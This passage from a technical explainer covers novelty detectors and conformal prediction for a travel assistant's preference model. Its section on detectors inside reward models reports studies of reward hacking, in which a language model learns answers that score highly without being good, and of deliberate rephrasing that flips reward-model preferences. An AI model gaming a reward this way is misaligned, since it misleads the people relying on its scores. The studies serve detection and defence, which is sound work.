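Suppose the past options cost €200 on average, with a standard deviation of €100, and took four hours, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Long trips were mostly cheap, so price and time have a correlation of −0.8. If we ignore the correlation, a seven-hour trip for €40 is 2.6 standard deviations from the average and a seven-hour trip for €400 is 2.8. Their Mahalanobis distances, which account for the correlation, are 2.0 and 6.3. If the past options follow a Gaussian distribution, about 14% of them are at least as far from the average as the first trip, and about two in a billion are at least as far as the second. This detector therefore flags the expensive slow trip on a holiday weekend, which the Laplace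 formula for a linear reward treated as an ordinary case.

An agent compares two options, so a detector can also score the difference d between their features. Either option can come first, so the average difference is zero and the squared distance is dᵀS⁻¹d, where S is the average of ddᵀ over the past choices. If every choice has a slope of 0.25 and the prior is weak, the Laplace formula gives a posterior variance for the reward gap of about 4/n times this squared distance, where n is the number of choices. The detector and the posterior then rank comparisons in the same order, and the detector adds information only if builders give it something the reward function lacks, such as extra features or the two options themselves.

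### The features decide which cases raise an alarm

Suppose every past choice was between a dawn trip and a later one that cost €50 more, and all the trips were refundable and on familiar airlines. Because refund terms and airline familiarity never varied, S has no inverse, so the builders add 0.01 to each diagonal entry. The table gives the Mahalanobis distance of four candidate actions, each €50 cheaper than its alternative, for detectors that use different features.

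| Candidate action | Price | Price, refunds | Price, refunds, departure time | Price, refunds, departure time, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn trip | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dawn trip, new airline | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Dawn trip, non-refundable | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Noon trip | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The detector with price, refunds and departure time raises an alarm for exactly the two actions that the preference model predicts badly. Adding the airline produces an unnecessary alarm, and leaving out departure time makes the detector miss the noon trip. But the builders could choose the right features only if they already knew what this traveller cares about. The value of 10.0 also depends on the constant they chose for the diagonal, and a smaller constant would have made it larger.

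*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) gives a related result for detectors that examine the predictions of a model of a physical system. Suppose that for each unit of change in the action, the true outcome changes by at least m and the model's prediction changes by at most L. The lower bound on the model's error then grows by m − L per unit, while the detector's score can change only in proportion to L. If a preference model has no refund column, its predictions stay the same when only the refund terms change, so L is zero for that change and a detector that uses only the model's output cannot detect it.

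### Estimated density

Another kind of detector estimates p(x), the probability density of past options around x, and raises an alarm where it is low. With a single Gaussian, −log p(x) is D(x)²/2 plus a constant, so the ranking is the same as for the Mahalanobis distance. A kernel density estimate is more flexible. It places a small bump K on each past option and averages them:

p(x) = (1/n) Σ K(x − xᵢ)

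If the traveller's record contains a cluster of cheap trains and a cluster of expensive flights, this density estimate can be low in the empty region between them, where the density of a single Gaussian would be high.

Density depends on how the builders measure the features. Suppose the density is 0.004 per euro at €40 and 0.0006 per euro at €400, which makes the €400 trip more unusual. If the builders record the natural logarithm of the price instead, they must multiply each density by the price. This gives 0.16 and 0.24, which makes the €40 trip more unusual.

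*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the probability of an input being unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), which does not change with the units of x. The density of familiar inputs, p(x), is only the denominator. For example, if familiar values follow a Gaussian centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, then −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar inputs, but the ratio is 0.002 at −2 and 7.4 at 2.

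Neural networks can estimate densities for images and text, but *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reviews several findings that these estimates are unreliable for detecting unfamiliar inputs. One explanation is that they mostly reflect low-level details that familiar and unfamiliar inputs share. A proposed alternative is to test whether an input is typical. In 64 dimensions, a standard Gaussian is densest at its centre, but nearly all samples from it lie about 8 units away, so a typicality test would flag a point at the centre as well as one much farther out than the samples. Li and colleagues reply that different notions of typicality can give very different results, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

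### Measuring a detector

Researchers usually summarize a detector's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Can Molecular Foundation Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) defines this as the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. If four familiar trips score 0.8, 1.1, 1.7 and 2.4 and two unfamiliar ones score 2.0 and 6.3, the unfamiliar trip scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5%. An uninformative detector has an AUROC of 50%.

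*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that an alarm's usefulness depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, while the AUROC does not. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate actions are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them while raising a false alarm for 10% of the rest. The assistant would interrupt the traveller about 108 times, and only 9 or 10 of those alarms would be correct.

The 10% in this example is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. Many papers report a similar figure called FPR@95, but some swap the roles of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and their FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. A low figure is good under either definition, but theirs measures missed cases rather than false alarms.

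### Energy scores and the missing zero

Some detectors need only a model's outputs. An image classifier gives each class a number called a logit, which is higher the more an image resembles that class's training examples. The energy score, −log Σ exp(logit), is high when every logit is low, which suggests that the image is unlike any of the classes.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, adapted this score to reward models by replacing the logits with the rewards of the two options:

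S = −log( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) )

One study used a reward model that compares English summaries and created unfamiliar inputs for it by translating the original text (the prompt), the summaries (the responses) or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Translated part | AUROC | FPR@95 | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72.3% |
| Prompt | 63.1% | 71.5% | 70.3% |
| Responses | 72.8% | 71.5% | 65.7% |
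| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% | 64.4% |

An FPR@95 near 71% is poor under either definition. Under one, the detector would have to flag 71% of the English inputs to catch 95% of the translated ones. Under the other, it would miss 71% of the translated inputs while passing 95% of the English ones. The last column also shows that novel inputs don't necessarily lead to many more errors. Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by only two percentage points, so a perfect detector of foreign prompts would mostly have flagged predictions as good as the usual ones. Translating the responses did more harm to both accuracy and calibration.

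Energy is a doubtful measure of familiarity for a preference model because a reward rises with how much the person likes an option. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, use a standard inequality which implies that, for two options, the energy is at most 0.69 below minus the higher reward, and never above it. High energy therefore means little more than that the person dislikes both options. The traveller's fitted reward function gives these scores:

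| Choice | Rewards | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar: €80 five-hour train or €140 three-hour flight | −4.1 and −4.3 | 3.5 |
| Familiar but disliked: €430 three-hour flight or €450 two-hour flight | −10.1 and −10.0 | 9.4 |
| Unfamiliar: €60 five-hour night train or €140 three-hour flight | −3.7 and −4.3 | 3.3 |

The detector would mark the two expensive flights as unfamiliar even if the record contained many like them, and would rate the night train as the most familiar of the three. The same effect may explain part of LeVine and colleagues' result, since a French summary of an English text is probably worse for an English reader.

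Rewards also have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to every reward lowers every energy by 10, which the builders can correct by moving the threshold. Moving the threshold is not enough if the added constant differs between situations, as Eisenstein and colleagues showed it can between prompts. An alarm could then depend on a constant that doesn't affect any predicted choice. Using only the gap between the two options' rewards removes the constant, but a small gap may just mean that the traveller likes both options equally. In LeVine and colleagues' tests with randomly altered words, the model's confidence, which depends only on the gap, detected the changes less well than energy did.

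The energy score has done badly on text even with ordinary classifiers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) gave school mathematics problems to a classifier trained to recognise toxic comments, and the energy score had an AUROC of 54.8% for detecting them. In other tests, they had the classifier abstain on the inputs that looked most unfamiliar by energy score, which barely reduced the error rate.

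### Detectors inside reward models

A reward model's internal features contain more information than its final score. In an early application to language models, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used such features to detect harmful requests, treating ordinary requests for help as the familiar data. A modified Mahalanobis distance detected them better than the standard one at every model size and layer tested.

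Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, used the distance to detect reward hacking, in which a language model learns to write answers that score highly without being good. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a code that keeps what helps to predict people's preferences and drops the rest. As familiar data, they took the codes of answers that the language model wrote before it was trained against the reward model. They then measured how far the code of each later answer lay from these familiar codes. They assumed that the familiar codes follow a Gaussian, which let them convert the distance into a p-value, and they counted an answer as an outlier if its p-value was below 0.01.

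Across four language models, the answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked lay much further out than the normal ones. The result depended on both the distance measure and the features. In a comparison on one model and dataset, Euclidean and cosine distances did not clearly separate the hacked answers from the normal ones, and outliers in a standard reward model's features were not reliably hacked answers. GPT-4's labels were based on known symptoms, such as excessive caution and repetition, so the tests provide little evidence about subtler faults. For a personal assistant, the compression is also a risk. If refund terms never affected the traveller's past choices, a code that keeps only what predicts those choices need not distinguish a non-refundable fare from a refundable one.

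Abbas and colleagues used a language model to generate the unfamiliar examples. Their reward model picked the better answer 98% of the time in chat but only 58% of the time in mathematics and coding, and they trained one extra layer to distinguish chat from the other two. This detector classified 94.8% of test inputs correctly when trained on generated examples of mathematics and code, and 95.2% when trained on real ones. Novelty coincided with error in this test because the researchers chose one category that the reward model handled well and one that it handled badly. Mathematics and code are also easy to distinguish from chat. A classifier trained the same way had an AUROC of 74.4% in a harder test, where the familiar and unfamiliar texts concerned different types of harmful behaviour.

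A travel assistant's builders could similarly make up examples of night trains and non-refundable fares, but this helps only if they think of the right examples. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then correctly classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to the familiar classes.

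Wrong predictions are hardest to detect when the inputs look familiar. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to produce such errors deliberately. The researchers found the words that most affected a reward model's scores, had GPT-4o rephrase them without changing the meaning, and repeated this until the model's preference flipped. On one dataset, a classifier using the reward models' ordinary internal features could barely distinguish the rephrased pairs from the originals, with AUROCs between 54% and 59% for four models. The AUROC rose above 98% when they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts those features into a much larger set, with only a few active at a time. The information was therefore present in the reward model, but training the classifier to find it required labelled examples of preference flips. For the traveller, those examples would be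 bookings that the preference model had already got wrong.

Distance from the training data and disagreement within an ensemble may also give conflicting estimates of uncertainty. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour, set at three different strengths. With stronger penalties, its answers lay closer to the reward models' training data, but disagreement among three reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09. This is weak evidence, because three settings would fall into that order by chance one time in six, and one of the paper's diagrams describes the same answers as far from the data.

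### Do detectors measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that a model trained only on familiar data cannot be expected to identify unfamiliar inputs, because it learns only the features that separate its training classes. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could detect dogs. The AUROC was 53.7%, because the training task did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

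To see how much a better score could help, they trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage ordinary detectors lack. Even this classifier made errors on difficult datasets, which suggests that the features lacked the necessary information. Irrelevant features caused much of the remaining error. Keeping only the most informative directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one kind of unfamiliar image made it worse at detecting others.

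They also criticize ensembles and Bayesian methods. They found that a Bayesian classifier became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as its training set grew and its epistemic uncertainty shrank. The uncertainty need not shrink when the new input has a feature that never varied in the old data, such as night travel. Where it does shrink, the past choices may determine the answer even though the input is new.

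*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) accepts that ordinary detectors do worse than a classifier that has seen the unfamiliar data, and finds the same gap on other datasets. It adds that some poor results come from faulty tests. One benchmark's "unfamiliar" set included a class from the training data, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

Li and colleagues recommend methods that directly estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Even a perfect estimate would not be enough for a travel assistant, because it would still flag the new airline. It would also miss a change in the traveller's tastes, because the detector examines only the options, not what the traveller would now choose. Their advice to decide first whether a model should detect a change or cope with it is more useful. When they trained an image classifier to be uncertain about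 unusual inputs, its accuracy on altered images of familiar objects fell by more than ten percentage points. An assistant trained to be uncertain about anything new might also become worse at predicting choices between ordinary flights with a new airline.

### One person's record is small

Abbas and colleagues trained most of their classifiers on about 6,000 examples, while a record of one person's choices might contain forty options. According to *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), simple statistical detectors perform poorly on data with many dimensions, and more sophisticated ones need large and varied datasets.

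Suppose the builders estimate μ and Σ from forty past options and set a threshold meant to flag 1% of familiar options. The last column shows how many it would actually flag if the options followed a Gaussian exactly.

| Features | Averages, variances and covariances to estimate | Familiar options flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2% |
| 10 | 65 | 12% |
| 30 | 495 | 97% |

The false alarms arise because the estimated covariance is, by chance, too small in some directions. Conformal p-values can correct the false-alarm rate by comparing a new score with the scores of held-out choices, but they do not make the distance more informative. Ignoring the correlations leaves far fewer numbers to estimate, but the detector then misses the expensive slow trip, whose distance falls from 6.3 to 2.8. Kernel density estimates need even more data. If each of ten features has only three levels, there are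 59,049 possible combinations, and forty options cover at most forty of them.

Builders could add other people's bookings to the familiar data, but the detector would then measure what is unusual for travellers in general. It might not flag a night train for someone who has never taken one. A compromise is to take the covariance from the population and measure distances from this traveller's own average. If 10% of all trips are overnight, the variance of the overnight column is 0.09, and a first night train adds 11 to the squared distance. This replaces the builders' arbitrary constant with a measured variance, but that variance reflects only how rare a feature is in the population. A first trip on an airline with 1% of all trips would add 101, although this traveller does not care who runs the flight.

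## Conformal prediction for a person's next choice

With ten features, a detector built from forty options flagged 12% of familiar trips instead of the intended 1%, because its threshold came from a formula that needs far more data. Conformal prediction sets thresholds by ranking held-out cases, so it doesn't need such a formula. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents it as a way to turn any model's rough measure of uncertainty into sets of outcomes that contain the true one at a chosen rate, called the coverage. For the traveller, the possible outcomes are taking the train and taking the flight.

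### From held-out choices to a set of options

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. The builders fit the preference model to part of the record and then leave it unchanged.
2. They score each of the n remaining choices by one minus the probability the model gave to the option the traveller chose. Unexpected choices get high scores.
3. They pick an error rate α, such as 0.1 for 90% coverage, and compute k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The threshold q is the kth smallest score.
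4. For a new choice, the prediction set contains every option that would score no higher than q if the traveller chose it.

Suppose the builders fit the model to 21 of the traveller's forty bookings and hold out the other 19, which get these scores:

0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22, 0.25, 0.27, 0.31, 0.33, 0.36, 0.38, 0.41, 0.44, 0.46, 0.52, 0.57, 0.62, 0.69, 0.81

For 90% coverage, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.69. Each prediction set therefore contains every option with a predicted probability of at least 31%. The model gives the €80 train a 55% chance against the €140 flight, so the set for that choice contains both. It gives the seven-hour afternoon train a 27% chance, so the set for that choice contains only the flight.

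### Why ranking gives a guarantee

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the held-out choices and the new one would not change their joint probability. Choices are exchangeable if they are independent and the person's tastes and the mix of options stay the same.

To prove the guarantee, give the new choice a score as well, based on the option the traveller will actually take. There are now twenty scores. If the choices are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The set contains the traveller's actual choice exactly when the new score is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. In general,

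P(the set contains the actual choice) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Rounding k up can raise coverage above the target, but by at most 1/(n + 1). Tied scores can increase it further. If all 19 held-out bookings were the same evenly split choice, each would score 0.5, and the set for another such choice would always contain both options.

The coverage proof does not assume that the model is accurate. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even random scores produce valid, though useless, sets. By contrast, the coverage of a 90% interval from a Bayesian posterior relies on the prior and the likelihood being right. Conformal prediction does assume exchangeability, so it can lose coverage when the person's tastes or situation change. Weighted versions correct for only some kinds of change.

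The builders must also fix α before looking at the data. If an assistant gets a two-option set at 90% and then tries lower levels until only one option remains, the guarantee no longer holds, as Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) explain in *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction*. Their alternative compares each outcome's score with the average score and excludes the outcome if the ratio reaches 1/α. The builders can then choose α after seeing the data, and the actual error rate divided by α will average at most one. For a preference model scored as above, however, this method cannot exclude any option at 90%, because an excluded outcome needs a score at least ten times the average, and the average is 0.38 while no score can exceed 1.

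### How many choices it takes

With eight held-out choices and a 90% target, k is 8.1 rounded up to 9, and there is no ninth score. The threshold is then infinite, so every set contains both options. A finite threshold requires

n ≥ 1/α − 1

which is 9 choices for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. Few personal records are long enough for a 99% target, even if the builders use none of the choices for fitting.

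Full conformal prediction avoids splitting the record. For each possible outcome of the new choice, the builders add that outcome to all forty bookings, refit the model and score all 41 choices. For 90% coverage, the outcome goes into the prediction set if the new choice's score is among the 37 smallest. Refitting for every outcome is often too slow, but a choice between two options needs only two refits.

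Refitting also makes the set respond more to missing evidence. In the Laplace example with twenty price choices and twenty time choices, the afternoon and overnight trains each had a 27% chance against the flight, which is a score of 0.73. If the builders add a booking of the afternoon train and refit, its score falls to 0.62. If they instead add a booking of the overnight train, its score falls further, to 0.51, because no past booking constrains the overnight weight. The overnight train is therefore more likely to stay in the set alongside the flight. A strong penalty on the overnight weight would remove most of this difference.

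### Coverage varies between calibration sets

The 90% figure is an average over the calibration sets (the held-out choices) that the builders might have drawn. Once they have set q to 0.69, the prediction sets have a fixed long-run coverage, which may be higher or lower than 90%. If the choices are independent and there are no ties, this coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, a result that *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) credits to Vladimir Vovk. If ties may occur, the distribution is a lower bound (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024).

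The table gives the range that contains the actual coverage for 90% of calibration sets when the target is 90%.

| Held-out choices | Rank of the threshold | Range of actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th | 72% to 99% |
| 19 | 18th | 77% to 98% |
| 99 | 90th | 85% to 94% |
| 999 | 900th | 88% to 92% |

About one in twelve calibration sets of 19 choices gives coverage below 80%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) finds that even with 100 calibration points, coverage varies so much between calibration sets that the guaranteed average is a poor guide to the coverage a user will get.

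Builders can get a stronger guarantee by using the largest of n held-out scores as the threshold. The probability that coverage falls below 90% is then 0.9ⁿ. With 29 held-out choices this is 4.7%, so they can be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage. The higher threshold produces more two-option sets.

### What the possible sets mean

With two options, the set depends only on the predicted probability and the threshold. The table compares the traveller's threshold of 0.69 with a threshold of 0.40, which could come from a model that predicts nearly all the held-out choices correctly.

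| Predicted chance of the train | Set when q = 0.69 | Set when q = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Flight | Flight |
| 45% | Both | None |
| 65% | Both | Train |
| 90% | Train | Train |

An empty set means that neither prediction was confident enough for this threshold, not that the traveller will take neither option. It always misses the actual choice, and the 10% error rate allows for such misses. An agent should treat an empty set as a sign of doubt, as it would a set with both options.

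A two-option set doesn't show whether the traveller is undecided or the model lacks evidence, because a prediction of 50% gives the same set either way. Asking the traveller would help if the model lacks evidence, but would reveal little if they are undecided.

A one-option set is more dangerous because it looks like a confident answer. The linear model gives the overnight train the same 27% chance as the afternoon train, so split conformal prediction returns the flight alone in both cases. Nothing in the calculation shows that the record contains no night trains.

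The builders can improve the result by using a score that includes epistemic uncertainty. If they average predictions over the Laplace posterior, the chances become about 30% for the afternoon train and 32% for the overnight one. With the cut-off still at 31%, the overnight set would contain both options and the afternoon set only the flight. But this narrow difference depends on the prior variance for night travel, which the builders chose. Conformal prediction adjusts how often the sets are right overall, but identifying the unusual cases depends on the score.

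### Average coverage and coverage for one kind of action

If 5% of the traveller's choices involve a night train, prediction sets that contain the traveller's actual choice in 94.7% of the other cases and in none of the night-train cases still have 90% coverage. This average over all choices is called marginal coverage. An agent deciding about a night train needs conditional coverage, which here means 90% coverage among choices that involve a night train.

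*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) cites proofs that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee exact conditional coverage for every possible input from a finite sample. With features such as price and time, a model's builders may never see the same input twice, so they cannot check coverage at that input.

Conformal prediction can achieve coverage for groups that the builders specify in advance. The simplest approach, Mondrian conformal prediction, gives each group its own threshold. At a 90% target, the night-train group would need at least nine held-out choices for a finite threshold. With no night trains in the record, every prediction set for that group would appropriately contain both options.

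The method by Gibbs and colleagues also allows groups to overlap, such as "night trains" and "trips over €200". It replaces the single threshold with one that depends on the groups a choice belongs to, and fits it with the new choice included. Each group's coverage is at least 1 − α and, for continuous scores, at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × share of choices in this group)

With two groups and 999 held-out choices, coverage for a group that makes up 5% of choices lies between 90% and 94%. With 19 held-out choices, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so the method could satisfy the guarantee by always including both options. The builders must also know which groups matter, because the guarantee does not apply separately to night trains unless they specify night trains as a group.

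### Calibrating with other people's choices

One person's record may be too short for calibration, but pooling choices from thousands of travellers can provide enough data. The coverage guarantee then applies to a randomly selected traveller. If the sets cover 95% of choices for nine travellers in ten and 45% for the tenth, average coverage is 90%. This average does not show which kind of traveller the assistant is serving.

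A better use of other people's data is to fit the model on everyone's choices but calibrate it on the traveller's own. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) does something similar for numerical outcomes. It pulls a person's estimated mean towards other people's, then applies conformal prediction to that person's data. This can make the prediction sets smaller. If other people's data are a poor guide to this person, the sets become less informative but keep their coverage. The person must still supply enough calibration data.

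When the calibration data comes from other people, the builders must account for one person's choices resembling each other more than different people's choices do. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) introduced hierarchical conformal prediction, which gives each person in the calibration data the same total weight, divided among that person's choices. It then adds one infinite score with the same total weight to represent the new person. With ten calibration people, the infinite score has a weight of 1/11, which is more than the 5% left over by a 95% target, so the threshold is infinite however many choices each person made.

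Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, extended the method to use the new person's first few observations. Their procedure randomly selects someone with a longer record and treats the new person's record as equally long, with only the first few entries known. It uses half of the known entries to help adjust the prediction, scores the other half, and gives the missing entries infinite scores.

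This assumes that people are exchangeable, that each person's observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and that the length of a person's record is unrelated to that distribution. The last assumption is doubtful for travel, because frequent travellers may have different tastes from people who travel once a year.

Mallick and colleagues tested the method on the incomes of recent immigrants in California, with districts in place of people. Each trial used 20 reference districts and targeted 90% coverage.

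| Earlier observations from the district | Average interval width | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $523,000 | 98% |
| 5 | $316,000 | 97% |
| 10 | $248,000 | 96% |
| 15 | $201,000 | 95% |
| 20 | $175,000 | 94% |

Standard conformal prediction within the district gave infinite intervals until there were 20 observations, because it used half of them for fitting. The new method did less well in a simulation with a 95% target, where its intervals were infinite with 0, 5 or 10 observations from the target group and finite with 15 or 20.

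These tests predicted numbers rather than choices, but they suggest that even five observations from one person could be useful. The guarantee still holds only on average across people, so a traveller with very unusual tastes could have much lower coverage, and a handful of bookings might not reveal it.

### Limiting a detector's false alarms

The same ranking can turn any novelty score into a statistical test. The builders compute the score for the candidate comparison and for n past comparisons that they did not use to build the detector. The conformal p-value is

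p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the candidate's) / (n + 1)

The assistant raises an alarm if p ≤ α. When the candidate is exchangeable with the held-out comparisons, its rank is equally likely to take any value, so the probability of a false alarm is at most α. This holds whether the score is a distance, an estimated density or ensemble disagreement. With 19 held-out comparisons, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would need at least 99 held-out comparisons.

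*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) applies this kind of calibration to a controller for physical systems. It shows that the false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets, following a Beta distribution. For example, a threshold set with 19 comparisons to give 10% false alarms would flag between 2% and 23% of familiar comparisons in nine out of ten calibration sets.

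The bound does not cover missed cases. A detector that outputs random numbers also satisfies it, and at a 10% false-alarm rate it would catch only 10% of unfamiliar actions.

### Sets for rewards that nobody observes

The methods so far predict what the traveller will choose. An agent may also need to estimate how strongly the traveller prefers one option to another, which is the gap between the options' rewards. Nobody observes this gap, so the agent's builders have no true values to calibrate against. *Beyond Prediction* (Zheng, Zhou and Zhu, 2026) addresses this with a method called LatentCP, which requires a known formula linking the hidden quantity to the observed outcome, such as the Bradley–Terry model, but no prior over the hidden quantity.

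LatentCP first builds a conformal set for the observed choice with an error rate γ smaller than α. For every possible reward gap, it then uses the formula to calculate the probability of a choice outside that set. It keeps the gaps for which this probability is at most γ/α.

The proof uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can greatly exceed its average. At the true gap, the probability that the choice falls outside the conformal set averages at most γ. This probability therefore exceeds γ/α in at most a fraction α of cases, so LatentCP discards the true gap at most that often.

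Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, worked out the result for two options. If the conformal set contains only A, the set of gaps is

r(A) − r(B) ≥ log((α − γ)/γ)

If the conformal set contains both options or neither, they keep every possible gap. With α = 0.1, a set containing only A has these implications:

| γ | Held-out choices needed | Smallest gap in favour of A | Chance of choosing A |
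|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 0 | At least 50% |
| 0.02 | 49 | 1.39 | At least 80% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 2.20 | At least 90% |

A smaller γ makes a one-option set more informative, but it also raises the coverage required of the conformal set, which makes one-option sets rarer. The method is least informative for a traveller who is known to be undecided. Forty evenly split bookings show that the gap is close to zero, but the conformal set contains both options, so LatentCP keeps every gap from minus infinity to infinity, just as it would with no evidence about the traveller.

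The guarantee requires that the pairs of situations and hidden gaps are exchangeable, that choices are independent given the gaps, and that the Bradley–Terry formula is correct. Liu and colleagues show that if the true choice probabilities differ from the formula's by Δ on average, the error rate can rise to α(1 + Δ/γ). With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, an average difference of five percentage points lowers the guaranteed coverage from 90% to 80%.

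LatentCP-DPO uses these sets to extend direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, it maximises the expected log-likelihood under the worst gap in the set. When the conformal set contains one answer and γ is less than half of α, training pulls the model's predicted preference for that answer towards 1 − γ/α, so the model does not become fully certain. When the set contains both answers, training pulls the prediction towards 50%. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting bias can persist however many unlabelled examples they add, because those examples do not make the conformal sets more precise.

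LatentCP-DPO was tested on Nectar, a dataset of ranked answers, using six answers per prompt and an eight-billion-parameter model. At the same target coverage, its sets of possible rankings were on average 2.8% smaller than those from both ordinary DPO and an adaptation of *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026), which uses conformal uncertainty to weight training examples. Its accuracy on pairs was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for both alternatives.

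These gains are small, and they concern predicted rankings because the true reward gaps in Nectar are unknown. The experiment used α = 0.3 and γ = 0.2. With those settings, a one-option set for a choice between two options would imply only that the person has at least a 33% chance of choosing that option. In simulations, Zheng and colleagues could check coverage of hidden quantities directly, and LatentCP met its 90% target in settings where several other methods fell well short.

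### Intervals for rewards that people rate

Ratings make calibration easier because builders can compare the prediction with a number. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to predict several quantiles of the rating an answer will receive. With ten equally probable bins, for example, the model would estimate the boundaries between the lowest tenth of ratings, the next tenth, and so on.

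For each held-out answer, the method finds the narrowest single bin, the narrowest run of two neighbouring bins, and so on. The score is the smallest number of bins whose narrowest run contains the actual rating. The usual ranking of held-out scores then determines how many bins a new answer's interval must include. If the threshold is nine bins, the interval is the narrowest run of nine. Its width can vary from answer to answer, unlike that of a fixed margin around each prediction.

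The average guarantee requires exchangeability, and its proof also uses the fact that longer runs contain the shorter ones. Pan and colleagues also prove approximate conditional coverage, but only as the calibration set grows without limit. That result also requires independent data, quantile estimates that converge to the true quantiles, and a distribution of ratings with a single peak for each answer. There is no reason to expect a model with no relevant training data to meet the quantile condition.

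To test whether the widths identify reliable predictions, they measured errors on the half of the test set with the lowest estimated uncertainty. The table gives R², the share of variation in the ratings that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Random half | Best competing method | Quantile-based intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
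| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

The widths were useful for selecting predictions in all three datasets, but the test did not measure coverage. Each method also chose its own half of the data, so R² depends partly on which answers that method selected.

Pan and colleagues interpret a wide interval as a sign that the reward model is unreliable. It may instead reflect real variation in ratings for such answers (aleatoric uncertainty), since quantile regression learns the spread of ratings in its training data. For a new kind of answer, the model extrapolates the quantiles just as it extrapolates the reward, so the interval could be narrow and wrong. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift may make the intervals less reliable.

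A travel assistant using this method would need the traveller to rate trips, because bookings show only which option the traveller preferred. It would also need intervals for the difference between two ratings, because separate intervals ignore the uncertainty that the two trips share.

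## How calibration fails when situations or tastes change

A low ECE on held-out choices is evidence that the model will be well calibrated on similar choices. Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage only if the next choice is exchangeable with the held-out ones. A change in either the options a person faces or their tastes can violate both conditions.

Suppose that 20% of the traveller's past choices were between long trips, and a new job raises that share to 80%. The traveller would still pay €25 to save an hour, so this is an option shift, which statisticians call covariate shift. If instead the traveller has a child and time away from home matters three times as much, the weight on each hour goes from −0.5 to −1.5, which is a taste change. For a choice between a seven-hour train for €50 and a three-hour flight for €200, the old reward function still predicts a 73% chance that the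 traveller takes the train, but the true chance has fallen to 5%.

### A taste change leaves the options looking familiar

An out-of-distribution detector computes its score from the options. If the booking site offers the same trips before and after the birth, the scores keep the same distribution and the detector raises alarms at the same rate. A different distance measure or a lower threshold would not help. Posteriors and ensembles fitted to the old bookings have the same problem, because those bookings still imply a consistent value for an hour.

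Whether a detector can flag a change such as the birth of a traveller's first child depends on what the model's builders record. If the model has a column for whether the traveller has a child, that column is zero for every choice before the birth, so the birth becomes an option shift that a detector can flag. But the detector would then flag every later trip, including those where the child doesn't affect the traveller's choice.

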